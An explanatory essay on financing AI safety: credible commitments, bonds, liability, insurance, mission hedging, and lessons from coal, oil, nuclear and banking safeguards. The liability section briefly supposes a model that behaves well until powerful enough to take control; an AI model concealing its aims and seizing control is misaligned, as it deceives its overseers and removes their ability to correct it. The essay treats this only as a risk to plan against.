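In Jones's model, with his other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. The danger would be no smaller, but the money would achieve too little to be worth spending. In practice, some spending would still make sense, because a few well-designed experiments could show what works and whether larger sums would help, at a cost far below 1% of GDP.

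Protection also takes time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner adjusts safety policy immediately, but a government may need five years to pass a law and train inspectors. In that time, technology will advance by about 10% if it grows 2% a year, or by about 61% if it grows 10% a year, as in Jones's thought experiment. With α = 1 and no other change in policy, the hazard will rise by the same percentages.

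Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example of a case where safety measures improve at a pace that growth can't speed up. The hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazards add up to 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. They use the same example in their slides for a January 2025 meeting to show that acceleration can increase total risk when policy doesn't respond to it.

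A company might train a dangerous AI system years before the economic gains from AI reach the governments that are supposed to pay for protection. But Jones's case for spending is based on Americans' current incomes and the value that American agencies already put on a life, so it doesn't require waiting for those gains.

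## What makes a promise to pay for safety later credible?

A self-funded safeguard works only if someone hands over the money when it is due. Suppose an AI company asks for permission to release a system that will earn it 100, and sincerely promises to spend 20 of that on safety research afterwards. Two years later, hospitals and banks depend on the system, nobody can easily withdraw the permission, and a rival is catching up. Breaking the promise would let the company keep 100 instead of 80 and spend the difference on more chips.

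A plan that is best when someone makes it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a government with good aims and accurate information can face this problem. For example, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain might announce that it won't build flood defences there. If people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the better choice, so they build on the flood plain anyway and the government pays for the defences.

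Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by following rules fixed in advance than by choosing whatever looks best at the time. Patents are an example. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but fewer people would invent things if they expected that. Governments therefore set inventors' rights beforehand.

They were writing about governments, but a company that already has its permission is in much the same position. Their flood plain example also applies to the public's side of the bargain. A government could warn AI companies that it will never pay for defences against their products. But if those products later threaten its power grid, it will pay anyway, and the companies can foresee this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar problem called charity hazard, in which the prospect of a government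 bailout limits what a company stands to lose.

People keep many promises they could profitably break. A company that needs a new permission every year has good reason to honour last year's promise, and so does one that could lose staff or customers by breaking its word. But these pressures are weakest for a single enormous payment due once the company is so rich that it needs little from anyone.

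### Hostages, courts and payment in advance

One way to make the promise credible is to hand over something valuable at the start. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called this a hostage. It doesn't have to be money. A supplier that builds a factory useful to only one customer has also put something at risk, because the factory loses its value if the relationship ends.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* explains the idea with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honor that trust. In the example above, the company gains 20 by breaking its promise. Suppose it first deposits 30 with a regulator as a hostage, which the regulator keeps if the company doesn't pay. Breaking the promise then leaves the company with 70, compared with 80 if it keeps the promise. Any deposit above 20 is enough if the regulator can always prove a breach.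 If the regulator can prove a breach only half the time, the deposit has to be more than 40. The deposit therefore has to be larger when it is harder to check whether a company has done the safety work.

A deposit can also compensate people if the company fails to pay. Even before payment is due, a company's willingness to post a deposit is some evidence that it intends to keep its promise, because posting one costs little if the company expects to get it back.

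Taking a hostage can also fail to secure a promise. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives an example from a twelfth-century English civil war. King Stephen gave John Marshal time before he had to surrender a castle, and took his son William as a guarantee. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could make more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. He had overestimated both how much John valued the hostage and his own willingness to carry out the threat.

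A cash deposit makes a company's promise to pay for safety later more credible, because a regulator will rarely be reluctant to keep the money if the company breaks its promise. A threat to switch off an AI system that hospitals depend on is less credible, because the regulator may be reluctant to harm patients.

Another remedy is to let a court or regulator enforce the promise, which then has to be exact. A judge can tell whether a company paid 2% of its revenue to a named trust by the end of March more easily than whether it "invested heavily in safety". Somebody also needs the legal right to sue, and the company must still have the money.

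The simplest remedy is to make the company pay before it gets permission, as some mining regulators do. If the technology hasn't earned the money yet, the company can sell shares on the strength of its future profits and use the proceeds to pay for safety now. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, notes in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that investors have valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If no investor will advance the money, the future wealth may be too uncertain for anyone's safety to depend on it.

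### When the harm is larger than the company

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to spend on safety even if it has promised nothing. But a company can't lose more than it has, so one that can't pay for all the harm it causes will treat that harm as if it were no larger than its assets (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and runs a 1% risk of causing harm of 1,000:

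expected harm to society = 1% × 1,000 = 10

expected loss to the firm = 1% × 100 = 1

Society should be willing to spend up to 10 to remove the risk, but the firm gains only if removing it costs less than 1. The firm would therefore turn down a safety system that costs 5 and go ahead with a project that earns it 4, even though the expected harm is 10. If the possible harm grew from 1,000 to a million, the firm's expected loss would still be 1. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that after a certain amount of damage, an AI company has no financial reason to care about causing more.

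An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may still be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster it causes. Much of its value is what investors expect it to earn in future, so it may be worth very little after the disaster, when the victims need the money.

The problem is smaller if the law makes firms pay only when they have been careless. Suppose the firm's expected loss from accidents is 1, and it can halve the risk by spending 0.6. If it always has to pay for accidents, the precaution saves it only 0.5, so the firm won't take it. If taking the precaution frees it from liability, it saves the whole 1, so it will. But a court then has to know which precautions a careful firm would take, and nobody has settled that for advanced AI.

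Firms like this also have little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost about 10, mostly to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the firm has installed the safety system, it will charge about 10 without it and almost nothing with it, so the firm will pay 5 for the system. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, so the firm has no reason to take care and may be more dangerous than it was without insurance. An AI insurer would have to judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster, which METR has found hard to do even with access to Anthropic's internal report.

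A regulator could instead admit only firms with assets of at least 1,000. But Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may exclude firms that ought to take part. A firm with assets of 100 could easily afford the expected harm of 10, but not the actual harm if the accident happened. Direct safety rules don't depend on a firm's wealth, but the regulator has to know what to require.

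Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a compromise taken from the nuclear industry. AI developers would be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to carry insurance. With a limit of 500, the firm in the example would pay a premium of about 5, which is half the expected cost to society but five times the firm's own expected loss without the scheme.

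None of this works for a catastrophe that leaves no court to award damages, no insurer to pay them and perhaps no victims to receive them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes awarding punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

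Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost 10,000, so the expected harm is again 10. The fault that could cause the catastrophe has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident first. If the court adds 50 to the damages for the minor accident, the company's expected loss rises by 20% × 50, or 10, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. But if the minor accident has only a 5% chance, the court would have to add 200, which is twice the company's assets.

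Weil admits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for risks that are unlikely to give warning. One example would be a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. According to Harvard College (2026), his framework also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. But an insurer, like the company, couldn't pay after the end of the world, so insurance can help only by making the company more careful beforehand.

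### Five ways to hold the money

The table compares the usual forms of five ways to pay for safety. The details depend on the contract and the country's bankruptcy law.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | When the company pays | If the company goes bankrupt | Who decides how to use the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company | Later, often once it is rich | There is probably nothing left to pay with, and usually nobody has a legal claim | The company |
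| Share of an internal budget | The company | As it does the work | Creditors claim what remains, and the work may stop | Managers, who can also change the share |
| Separately held fund | Trustees or an independent foundation | In advance or in instalments | Money already in the fund is normally safe, but new instalments stop | The trustees, within the fund's rules |
| Bond or insurance policy | A regulator, bank or insurer | Before it may operate, and then regularly | The bond or policy can still pay, up to its limit | The regulator, insurer or court, under agreed terms |
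| Tax or levy | The government | While it operates, often in proportion to its sales or profits | The government keeps what it has collected, and other companies go on paying | Legislators or a public agency |

A pledge is more credible if it is a binding contract, as in the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. An internal budget is less secure than a separate fund, but it can be put to use faster because the company already has the staff, computers and models that safety researchers need, whereas trustees would have to find people to give the money to. A fund's security also depends on what it owns. If the company fills it with its own shares, the fund will lose value when the company does.

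Bonds and insurance suit harms that people can define in advance and repair afterwards. They don't normally pay for years of research into preventing a harm that hasn't happened. A levy can pay for that research, and it also applies to companies that never promised to fund safety. But governments have time-inconsistency problems too, and a later government may spend the money on something else, such as roads. Legislators could reduce this risk by passing a law that sends the levy to a separate fund, though they could also change that law later.

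Insurance for AI catastrophes is still mostly an idea. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, through which the leading AI companies would insure one another. These companies know more about AI than an ordinary insurer does, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But an accident at one company could easily make investors abandon all of them, so the members might be unable to pay the claim.

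Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors pay the full amount at the start. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer gets the money, and otherwise the investors get it back with interest. Paying upfront removes the worry about whether the money will be available, but the bonds are expensive. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that nobody has created such bonds for AI because there is no accepted definition of the event that would trigger payment. An earthquake bond can use the earthquake's measured strength. An outage would be a poor trigger for an AI bond, because a service might go offline without costing its customers much, or cause huge losses while still running.

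Trout thinks governments should require AI developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or mutual. He would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk. He expects a specialised insurer or mutual to reduce harm if its efforts to make companies careful outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund this research. His conclusion depends on insurers learning to tell which developers are safe, and they have very few AI catastrophes to learn from.

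### When the money and the danger rise together

Many people who want to pay for AI safety hold their wealth in AI companies, and Lewars warns that this wealth could disappear quickly. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026. He also cites a study of some 26,000 American shares since 1926, most of which returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. If AI shares crash, many safety donors will lose their money at the same time, and Lewars expects each remaining dollar to be most valuable then. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, likewise calls AI safety donors "massively overexposed to Anthropic" and advises shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can.

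But there is an argument for holding these shares. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, asks how a charitable foundation should invest if a company's success makes the foundation's work harder. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for instance, might buy extra tobacco shares. The shares would rise if people smoked more, so the foundation would have more money when more people needed help quitting, and less when fewer did. Roth Tran calls this mission hedging.

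Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging investing in evil* (2018). Suppose a safety fund can hold a mixture of investments that will be worth 100 whatever happens, or AI shares that will be worth 150 if AI advances fast and 40 if it advances slowly. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the AI shares are worth slightly less on average, at 95. If each unit of money buys three units of safety when AI advances fast and one when it advances slowly, the results are:

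mixed investments: (100 × 3 + 100 × 1) ÷ 2 = 200

AI shares: (150 × 3 + 40 × 1) ÷ 2 = 245

The AI shares buy more safety although they earn less money, because they pay out when money is most useful. Roth Tran's model separates these two effects:

gain from AI shares = average usefulness of money × difference in average value + covariance

Covariance measures how far the shares' extra value and the usefulness of money rise and fall together. Here it is 55, so the gain is 2 × (−5) + 55 = 45. The whole case for mission hedging rests on that second term, which can also be zero or negative:

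| Safety bought by each unit of money | Mixed investments | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 if AI advances fast, 1 if slowly | 200 | 245 |
| 2 in either case | 200 | 190 |
| 1 if AI advances fast, 3 if slowly | 200 | 135 |

In this example, the AI shares are the better choice only if money is at least 1.2 times as useful in the fast case.

It isn't clear which row describes AI. Fast progress makes the danger more urgent, and a fund could use the extra money to hire researchers or buy computing power. But Hillebrandt points out that the help may come too late. In the fast case, other donors with AI shares will also be rich, so the best projects may already be funded. Shares can also fall while the danger grows, for example if investors decide that AI companies will never make a profit. In the worst case, as Hillebrandt puts it, "you can't short the apocalypse", because nobody would be left to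 collect the winnings.

Buying AI shares might also speed up the danger. Roth Tran finds little evidence that a typical foundation's purchases of publicly traded shares would change what a company does. In one model she cites, a polluting firm cleans up only if at least 20% of its investors are concerned about pollution. But money invested directly in a young company can pay for work that would not otherwise have happened. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and her paper recommends judging each case separately.

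Her basic model also assumes that owning the shares doesn't change how the foundation spends its money. In AI this is doubtful. A donor with a fortune in AI shares may make them more valuable by paying for better ways to test models, but could lose most of that fortune by paying for a campaign to pause AI development if it succeeds. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, and many of its members work on AI safety. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) argues that a shared financial interest in Anthropic's success, along with shared friends and advisers, will influence which safety work gets money. The essay acknowledges that governments and other foundations are starting to pay for this work, which may weaken that influence.

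Donors can reduce both problems by selling some shares as the price rises and letting people with no stake in the industry choose the projects. They don't have to wait for AI companies to make large profits, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect those profits. Rules on when staff may sell their shares can still delay sales.

A levy can tie safety funding to danger without making anyone a shareholder. Hillebrandt gives the example of a government that spends a fixed percentage of its tobacco tax on campaigns against smoking, so funding for the campaigns grows with tobacco sales. A levy on AI companies' revenue would similarly grow with the industry. But a government that came to rely on the levy might be reluctant to restrict the companies that pay it.

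## Which industries have paid for their safeguards out of their own revenue?

Bonds, trust funds and insurance are easier to judge in industries that have used them for decades. The table compares five American schemes that made dangerous industries pay for their own safeguards. The first two left the public exposed to large bills, and the other three mostly did better.

| Scheme | Did anyone know the cost? | Was the money out of the operator's reach? | Did someone update the amount? | Could someone refuse permission to operate? |
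|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal companies' guarantees of their own clean-up | Fairly well, except for polluted water | No | Yes | Yes, but Wyoming did not dare to |
| Bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land | Roughly | Yes, but there was very little of it | Not the minimums, for over 50 years | Yes, before drilling |
| Trust funds for dismantling reactors | Roughly | Yes | Yes, at least every two years | Yes |
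| Deposit insurance | No | Yes | Yes, though Congress limited the charges for ten years | Yes |
| Boiler insurance | Yes, from many past explosions | Yes | Yes, when the policy came up for renewal | At first the insurer could refuse only its cover |

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A 1977 law requires American coal companies to restore the land they dig up. They must reshape the ground, replant it and show that the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. To get a permit, a company must guarantee enough money for the regulator to finish the job if the company doesn't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, described this system in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

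Most coal companies buy a surety bond, in which another firm promises to pay. But the law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is only the company's own promise. To qualify, a company must have a history of solvency and pass one of several financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds can't exceed a quarter of its net worth in the United States.

When federal officials wrote these rules in 1983, they believed some coal companies were sound enough to make bankruptcy unlikely. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016, with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them.

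The net-worth limit gave little warning because it relied on the companies' own accounts. Cohn (2018) reports in *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a paper for a campaign group in the western states, that Peabody cut the value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion when it came out of bankruptcy. Regulators had also accepted guarantees from healthy-looking subsidiaries of Arch and Peabody without having to look at the parent companies' debts. The subsidiaries had pledged their own assets against those debts, so they went bankrupt on the same day as their parents.

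In 2015 Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the order came too late, and Alpha went bankrupt without complying. The state could have stopped the mining, but that would have cut off the income most likely to pay for restoring the land, so it let Alpha keep mining without a valid guarantee. In return, it got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of what it was owed, in case the company had to sell everything. According to Cohn, Alpha cited the demands of Wyoming and West Virginia as a reason for its bankruptcy. Regulators are tempted not to ask a weak company for better security because doing so may bankrupt it.

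Luckily for the public, all three companies reorganised and agreed to replace their self-bonds, mostly with surety bonds. In the four western states that Cohn studied, self-bonds fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in 2018, and the companies that still used them generally had good credit ratings.

The replacements were also cheaper than the companies had feared. Another coal company, Cloud Peak Energy, had to put up only 15% of the value of its surety bonds as collateral in 2016, and 5.5% a year later. Its bond providers may have asked for too little, since Cloud Peak went bankrupt in 2019. But they had their own money at stake, and the public could collect from them as well as from Cloud Peak.

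Even a guarantee from someone else can be too small. Companies forfeited more than 450 financial guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that the money covered the work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and that officials didn't yet know about the rest. Polluted water is a common reason for a shortfall. Regulators aren't allowed to approve a mine if they expect it to pollute water for a long time, so the original guarantee includes no money for treating it. If they discover the pollution near the end of the mine's life, the company may no longer have the money to treat it.

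Some companies in Pennsylvania pay for water treatment through trust funds. In July 2026, 69 of these trusts were fully funded and together held $356.9 million against a target of $276.6 million, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Bureau of Mining Programs July 23, 2026 Update* (2026). Another seven were partly funded and held $56.9 million of the $125 million they needed.

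The federal mining office responded to the bankruptcies in August 2016 with an advisory reminding states that even companies that pass the financial tests are not entitled to self-bond (OSMRE 2016). The office withdrew the advisory the next year, after a new administration ordered a review of rules that might burden energy producers. Virginia has stopped accepting self-bonds, and Wyoming Public Media's *EQC Approves Revised Self-Bonding Rules To Reduce Risk* reports that a state council approved limits on them in Wyoming. In 2018, GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonds for coal, the only energy or mining industry it had reviewed in which federal rules allowed them. GAO notes that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

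### Oil wells with bonds that were too small

Oil and gas companies on federal land must post a bond before they disturb the ground. The government can keep the money if a company walks away, but for decades the bonds were very small. In 2018 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees these wells, held an average of $2,122 per well, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019). Plugging a well and restoring the land around it typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and about $145,000 at the high end. GAO judged that 84% of the bonds it could match to wells were probably too small to pay for this work on all the wells they covered.

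Most companies posted only the legal minimum, which the government had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s. It was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state and $150,000 for all its wells in the country. Adjusted for inflation, the $10,000 minimum would have been about $66,000 by 2018.

The minimum bond also stayed the same however many wells a company drilled. Suppose a company had 20 wells on one lease, each cheap to clean up at $20,000. It could walk away from the $400,000 bill and lose only its $10,000 bond, unless the government collected the rest in court. A lawsuit would do little to deter a small company with few other assets, because it couldn't pay the judgment. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, cites a 2024 government figure that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, at $671 per well.

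In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. Under that rule, the company with 20 wells would have to post enough to clean up seven of them. The bureau later gave companies an extra year, until June 2027, to raise their existing statewide bonds to the new minimum. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (2026) proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether it should also bring back nationwide bonds. It took comments until August 24.

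The bureau argues that large bonds tie up money that companies could spend on producing oil and gas, and that many small companies can't get them at a reasonable price. It acknowledges that lower minimums could give companies less reason to clean up. Its answer is to review each bond at least every five years and ask for more where the risk is high. If that worked, it would be better than a flat minimum, because a company with 300 old wells should post more than a company with three new ones. But GAO found in 2018 that the bureau had trouble carrying out such reviews. And if a review finds that a company is in trouble, the bureau is in the same position as Wyoming, asking for money the company may not have.

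These federal bonds explain only a small part of the national problem. The bureau found 89 newly abandoned wells on its land between July 2017 and April 2019. Far more are on state and private land, where states set the rules, and some date from before there were any rules. A survey of states counted 92,203 documented wells with no solvent owner in 2020 and 141,959 in 2023. The Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025) attributes most of this rise to better counting. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) gives a lower figure of just under 118,000. The number of undocumented wells is unknown.

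The public is paying for the clean-up. Congress provided $4.677 billion in 2021, and the government had distributed about $1.85 billion of it by September 2025. States had used their share to plug 10,257 wells by June 2025, about 7% of the number documented in 2023. The Bureau of Land Management received $35 million to plug 93 wells, or about $376,000 per well, which is more than twice even the higher minimum for a lease.

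Paying late can also mean paying for the wrong things. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) studied wells in six states and found that for most of them, cleanup cost more than it was worth to society. It concludes that choosing the wells better could reverse this result. Congress also set aside $700 million in grants to help states improve their plugging rules and programmes, which might reduce the number of abandoned wells in future. In June 2026, S&P Global reported that the government had still not offered the grants.

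### Trust funds for dismantling reactors

Dismantling a nuclear reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the owner must pay after the reactor has stopped earning money. Under rules from 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires owners to arrange the funding in advance. Most pay into a trust fund that is separate from the company's other assets and outside its control. An owner can spend only 23% of the required minimum before it gives the NRC a detailed cost estimate for its own site.

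The NRC sets the minimum with a formula. For a large reactor of the most common American type, it is:

minimum fund = $105 million × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labour cost three times as much as in 1986, energy twice as much and burial ten times as much, the multiplier would be 4.41 and the minimum $463 million. If the minimum were fixed, as it is for oil wells, it would still be $105 million. Owners report to the NRC on their funds at least every two years, and every year once a reactor is close to shutting down.

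The formula is only a rough guide. In 2012 GAO compared it with detailed estimates for 12 reactors and found that for five of them it covered only 57–76% of the expected cost. The funds also hold shares, which can lose value. After the 2008 financial crash, the funds for about a quarter of US reactors fell below the minimum. The NRC asked the owners how they would close the gap, which they could do by paying in more, getting a guarantee from a parent company, or getting permission to run the reactor for longer so that the fund had more time to grow. A parent's guarantee has the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond, but here it had to cover only the shortfall, because the rest of the money was already in the trust.

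The system has worked fairly well so far. Owners have completely dismantled at least ten American power reactors. The Californian company PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 while it was finishing dismantling its Humboldt Bay reactor. Creditors could not take the money in the trust, and PG&E completed the job, which allowed the NRC to end the reactor's licence in 2021.

This worked partly because many owners were monopolies, and state regulators let them add the cost of dismantling to customers' bills. They could save for decades without losing business to cheaper rivals. An oil driller can't do this because it sells at the world price, and an AI company has to keep up with its rivals.

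A reactor that closes early can leave its decommissioning fund short. When Vermont Yankee shut down at the end of 2014, its fund held about $665 million, but the owner estimated that decommissioning, including looking after the used fuel, would cost $1.24 billion. The owner planned to leave the reactor standing for decades while the fund grew, but later sold it to a company that promised to finish most of the work by 2030. Waiting is reasonable for a closed reactor because it slowly becomes less radioactive, but would not be if the danger were growing faster than the fund.

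### Banks that pay for one another's failures

If customers fear for their savings, they may all try to withdraw them at once, which can ruin even a sound bank. Since 1934 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, has prevented most such panics by guaranteeing deposits up to a limit. It charges the banks for this guarantee and keeps the money in a fund they can't withdraw from.

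Nobody can predict what the next banking crisis will cost, so the FDIC needs a way to collect more from banks if its fund proves too small. It had to do so in 2009. From 1996 to 2006, the law had barred it from charging most banks, because the fund was above its target and the banks looked healthy. The fund held about $52 billion at the end of 2007. Then banks began to fail, 140 of them in 2009 alone, and by the end of that year the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit.

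A negative balance meant that the FDIC expected to pay out more than the fund owned. The FDIC still had cash, but was in danger of running out. It imposed a special charge of about $5.5 billion on the banks to improve the balance. To raise cash, it also made them pay more than three years' ordinary charges in advance, which brought in about $46 billion at once. The FDIC could use this prepayment to cover the next failures, but it counted towards the fund's balance only gradually, as each quarter's charge fell due. The balance was positive again by mid-2011. No customer lost an insured deposit, and the FDIC did not draw on its credit line from the Treasury.

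That credit line, which was worth $100 billion and could temporarily rise to $500 billion, still gave depositors good reason to believe the guarantee even when the fund was below zero. The government also rescued several very large banks by other means. The banks refilled the insurance fund, but in an economy that public money had helped to support.

The same design failed for savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. They paid for a sister fund, but by the late 1980s their losses were far larger than it could cover. The fund couldn't pay off the depositors of every insolvent association, so regulators let many stay open, and some ran up much bigger losses by gambling on risky loans. Congress abolished the fund in 1989. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC later estimated that the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion and the industry $29 billion.

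The regulators had the legal power to close these associations, just as Wyoming had the power to stop Alpha's mining, but neither had the money to deal with the consequences. A well-filled fund therefore pays for damage and also makes it possible for a regulator to use that power.

Banks have continued to pay. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the government also protected deposits above the insured limit, and the FDIC recovered the cost from other banks through another special charge. By September 2025 the fund held about $150 billion.

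### Insurers that inspected boilers

Steam boilers powered much of nineteenth-century industry, and they often exploded. Engineers and factory owners in Manchester set up an association in the 1850s to inspect its members' boilers. In 1866 businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which combined inspection with insurance.

The boiler's owner paid a premium, and the insurer's inspector examined the boiler for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves. The owner had to make the repairs the inspector asked for or risk losing the insurance. If the inspector missed a dangerous crack and the boiler exploded, the insurer had to pay, so it had a strong reason to inspect carefully. It usually spent more on inspections than on claims. It could also check whether its customers were taking care, because a trained person with a lamp and a hammer could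 find many of the faults.

It is harder to say how many explosions this prevented. By a widely repeated count, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910, with 1,300 to 1,400 explosions a year by the end of that period. The annual number kept rising for four decades after the Hartford company opened. Inspection may still have helped, because the number of boilers was also rising quickly and many owners had no insurance. Even if insured boilers exploded less often, that wouldn't prove inspection was the reason, since careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance.

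An owner who didn't like the inspector's advice could do without the insurance. That changed after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. The state soon adopted rules for building boilers, and in 1915 American mechanical engineers published a national code that other states wrote into law. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades. Inspection, the code, better steel and the switch to electric motors all came around the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

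Many states now require a certificate to operate a boiler and accept an insurance company's inspection as grounds for issuing one. The owner pays for the inspection, the insurer loses money if the inspection is careless, and the state can shut the boiler down.

### How far the comparison reaches

These five schemes illustrate different designs. They are not a random sample, and someone could find many more failures or successes, so two bad results and three better ones don't show how often industries pay for their own safeguards. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to design. For example, the NRC can study the accounts of about a hundred reactors every two years much more easily than the Bureau of Land Management can review the bonds for some 91,000 wells.

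The dangers were also much easier to insure against than an AI catastrophe. A boiler explosion destroys a factory and an abandoned well spoils a field, which is terrible for the people nearby, but society survives and learns from it. Insurers learned from a thousand explosions a year which boilers were dangerous and what to charge. The FDIC could refill its fund because most banks were still in business.

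In most of these industries, people also knew how to use the money. Engineers know how to plug a well or dismantle a reactor, but there is no proven method for alignment that a trust fund could pay for. The reactor funds pay only for dismantling, not for accidents.

For these reasons, the successes are weak evidence that similar schemes would work for AI. The failures are more informative. Wyoming knew roughly what restoring the land would cost, had a legal right to the money and could have stopped the mining, yet it still went 17 months without a valid guarantee. An AI regulator would face richer companies, but also costs that nobody can estimate. It would have at least as much trouble if it didn't ask for the money until the money was needed.

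## What happened when a hazard was accepted on the promise of a later remedy?

The trust funds for dismantling American reactors don't cover disposal of the used fuel. Electricity customers paid for that separately, and the federal government now holds about $51 billion for it but has not buried any of the power companies' fuel.

### Reactors licensed on a prediction

Fuel rods last four to six years in a reactor. When they come out, they can give anyone standing nearby a fatal dose of radiation within minutes, and they stay dangerous for many thousands of years. Owners cool them in deep pools and later move some of them into steel and concrete casks. Experts agree that the fuel should end up in a repository, a set of tunnels deep in stable rock.

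The United States licensed nuclear reactors before it had a safe way to dispose of their waste. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused a request to stop licensing reactors until it had established that safe disposal was possible. It said it would not keep licensing them without reasonable confidence that disposal would come "in due course", according to a 1978 ruling published by Justia. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the NRC to examine whether this confidence was justified. Meanwhile, the court left disputed permits for two plants in force because cancelling them would have effectively shut the plants.

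The NRC answered in 1984. In the decision, which opens the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Waste Confidence Positions*, it found that a repository was technically feasible and that at least one would be open by 2007–09. It admitted that this was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction", and it kept changing the date:

| Year | When the NRC expected a repository |
|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–09 |
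| 1990 | By 2025 |
| 2008 (proposal) | Within 50–60 years after a reactor's licence ends |
| 2010 | "When necessary" |

Under the 2008 proposal, fuel from a reactor licensed until 2040 might have had to wait until 2100 for a disposal site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) gave no date. The commission explained that the politics of choosing a site made any date premature.

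Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged this finding. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw it out because the NRC had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. The court wrote that the NRC apparently had no long-term plan "other than hoping for a geologic repository".

The NRC then issued no final reactor licences for two years, though existing reactors kept running. In 2014 it adopted a new rule, backed by a study of what would happen if the fuel stayed in storage indefinitely, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld both. The NRC no longer needed to be confident that a repository would be built before it licensed a reactor.

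The NRC's other main prediction, that owners could store the fuel safely in the meantime, has held up much better. So far the lack of a repository has cost the public a lot of money but has not caused a disaster.

### A full fund and no repository

Congress had tried to settle the matter with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. From 1983, power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, a fee they passed on to customers. In return, the Department of Energy signed contracts to start taking the companies' used fuel by January 31, 1998.

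The department was supposed to compare several sites. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada and dropped the other two finalists, in Texas and Washington state. Nevada fought the choice for decades. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto, as the law allowed.

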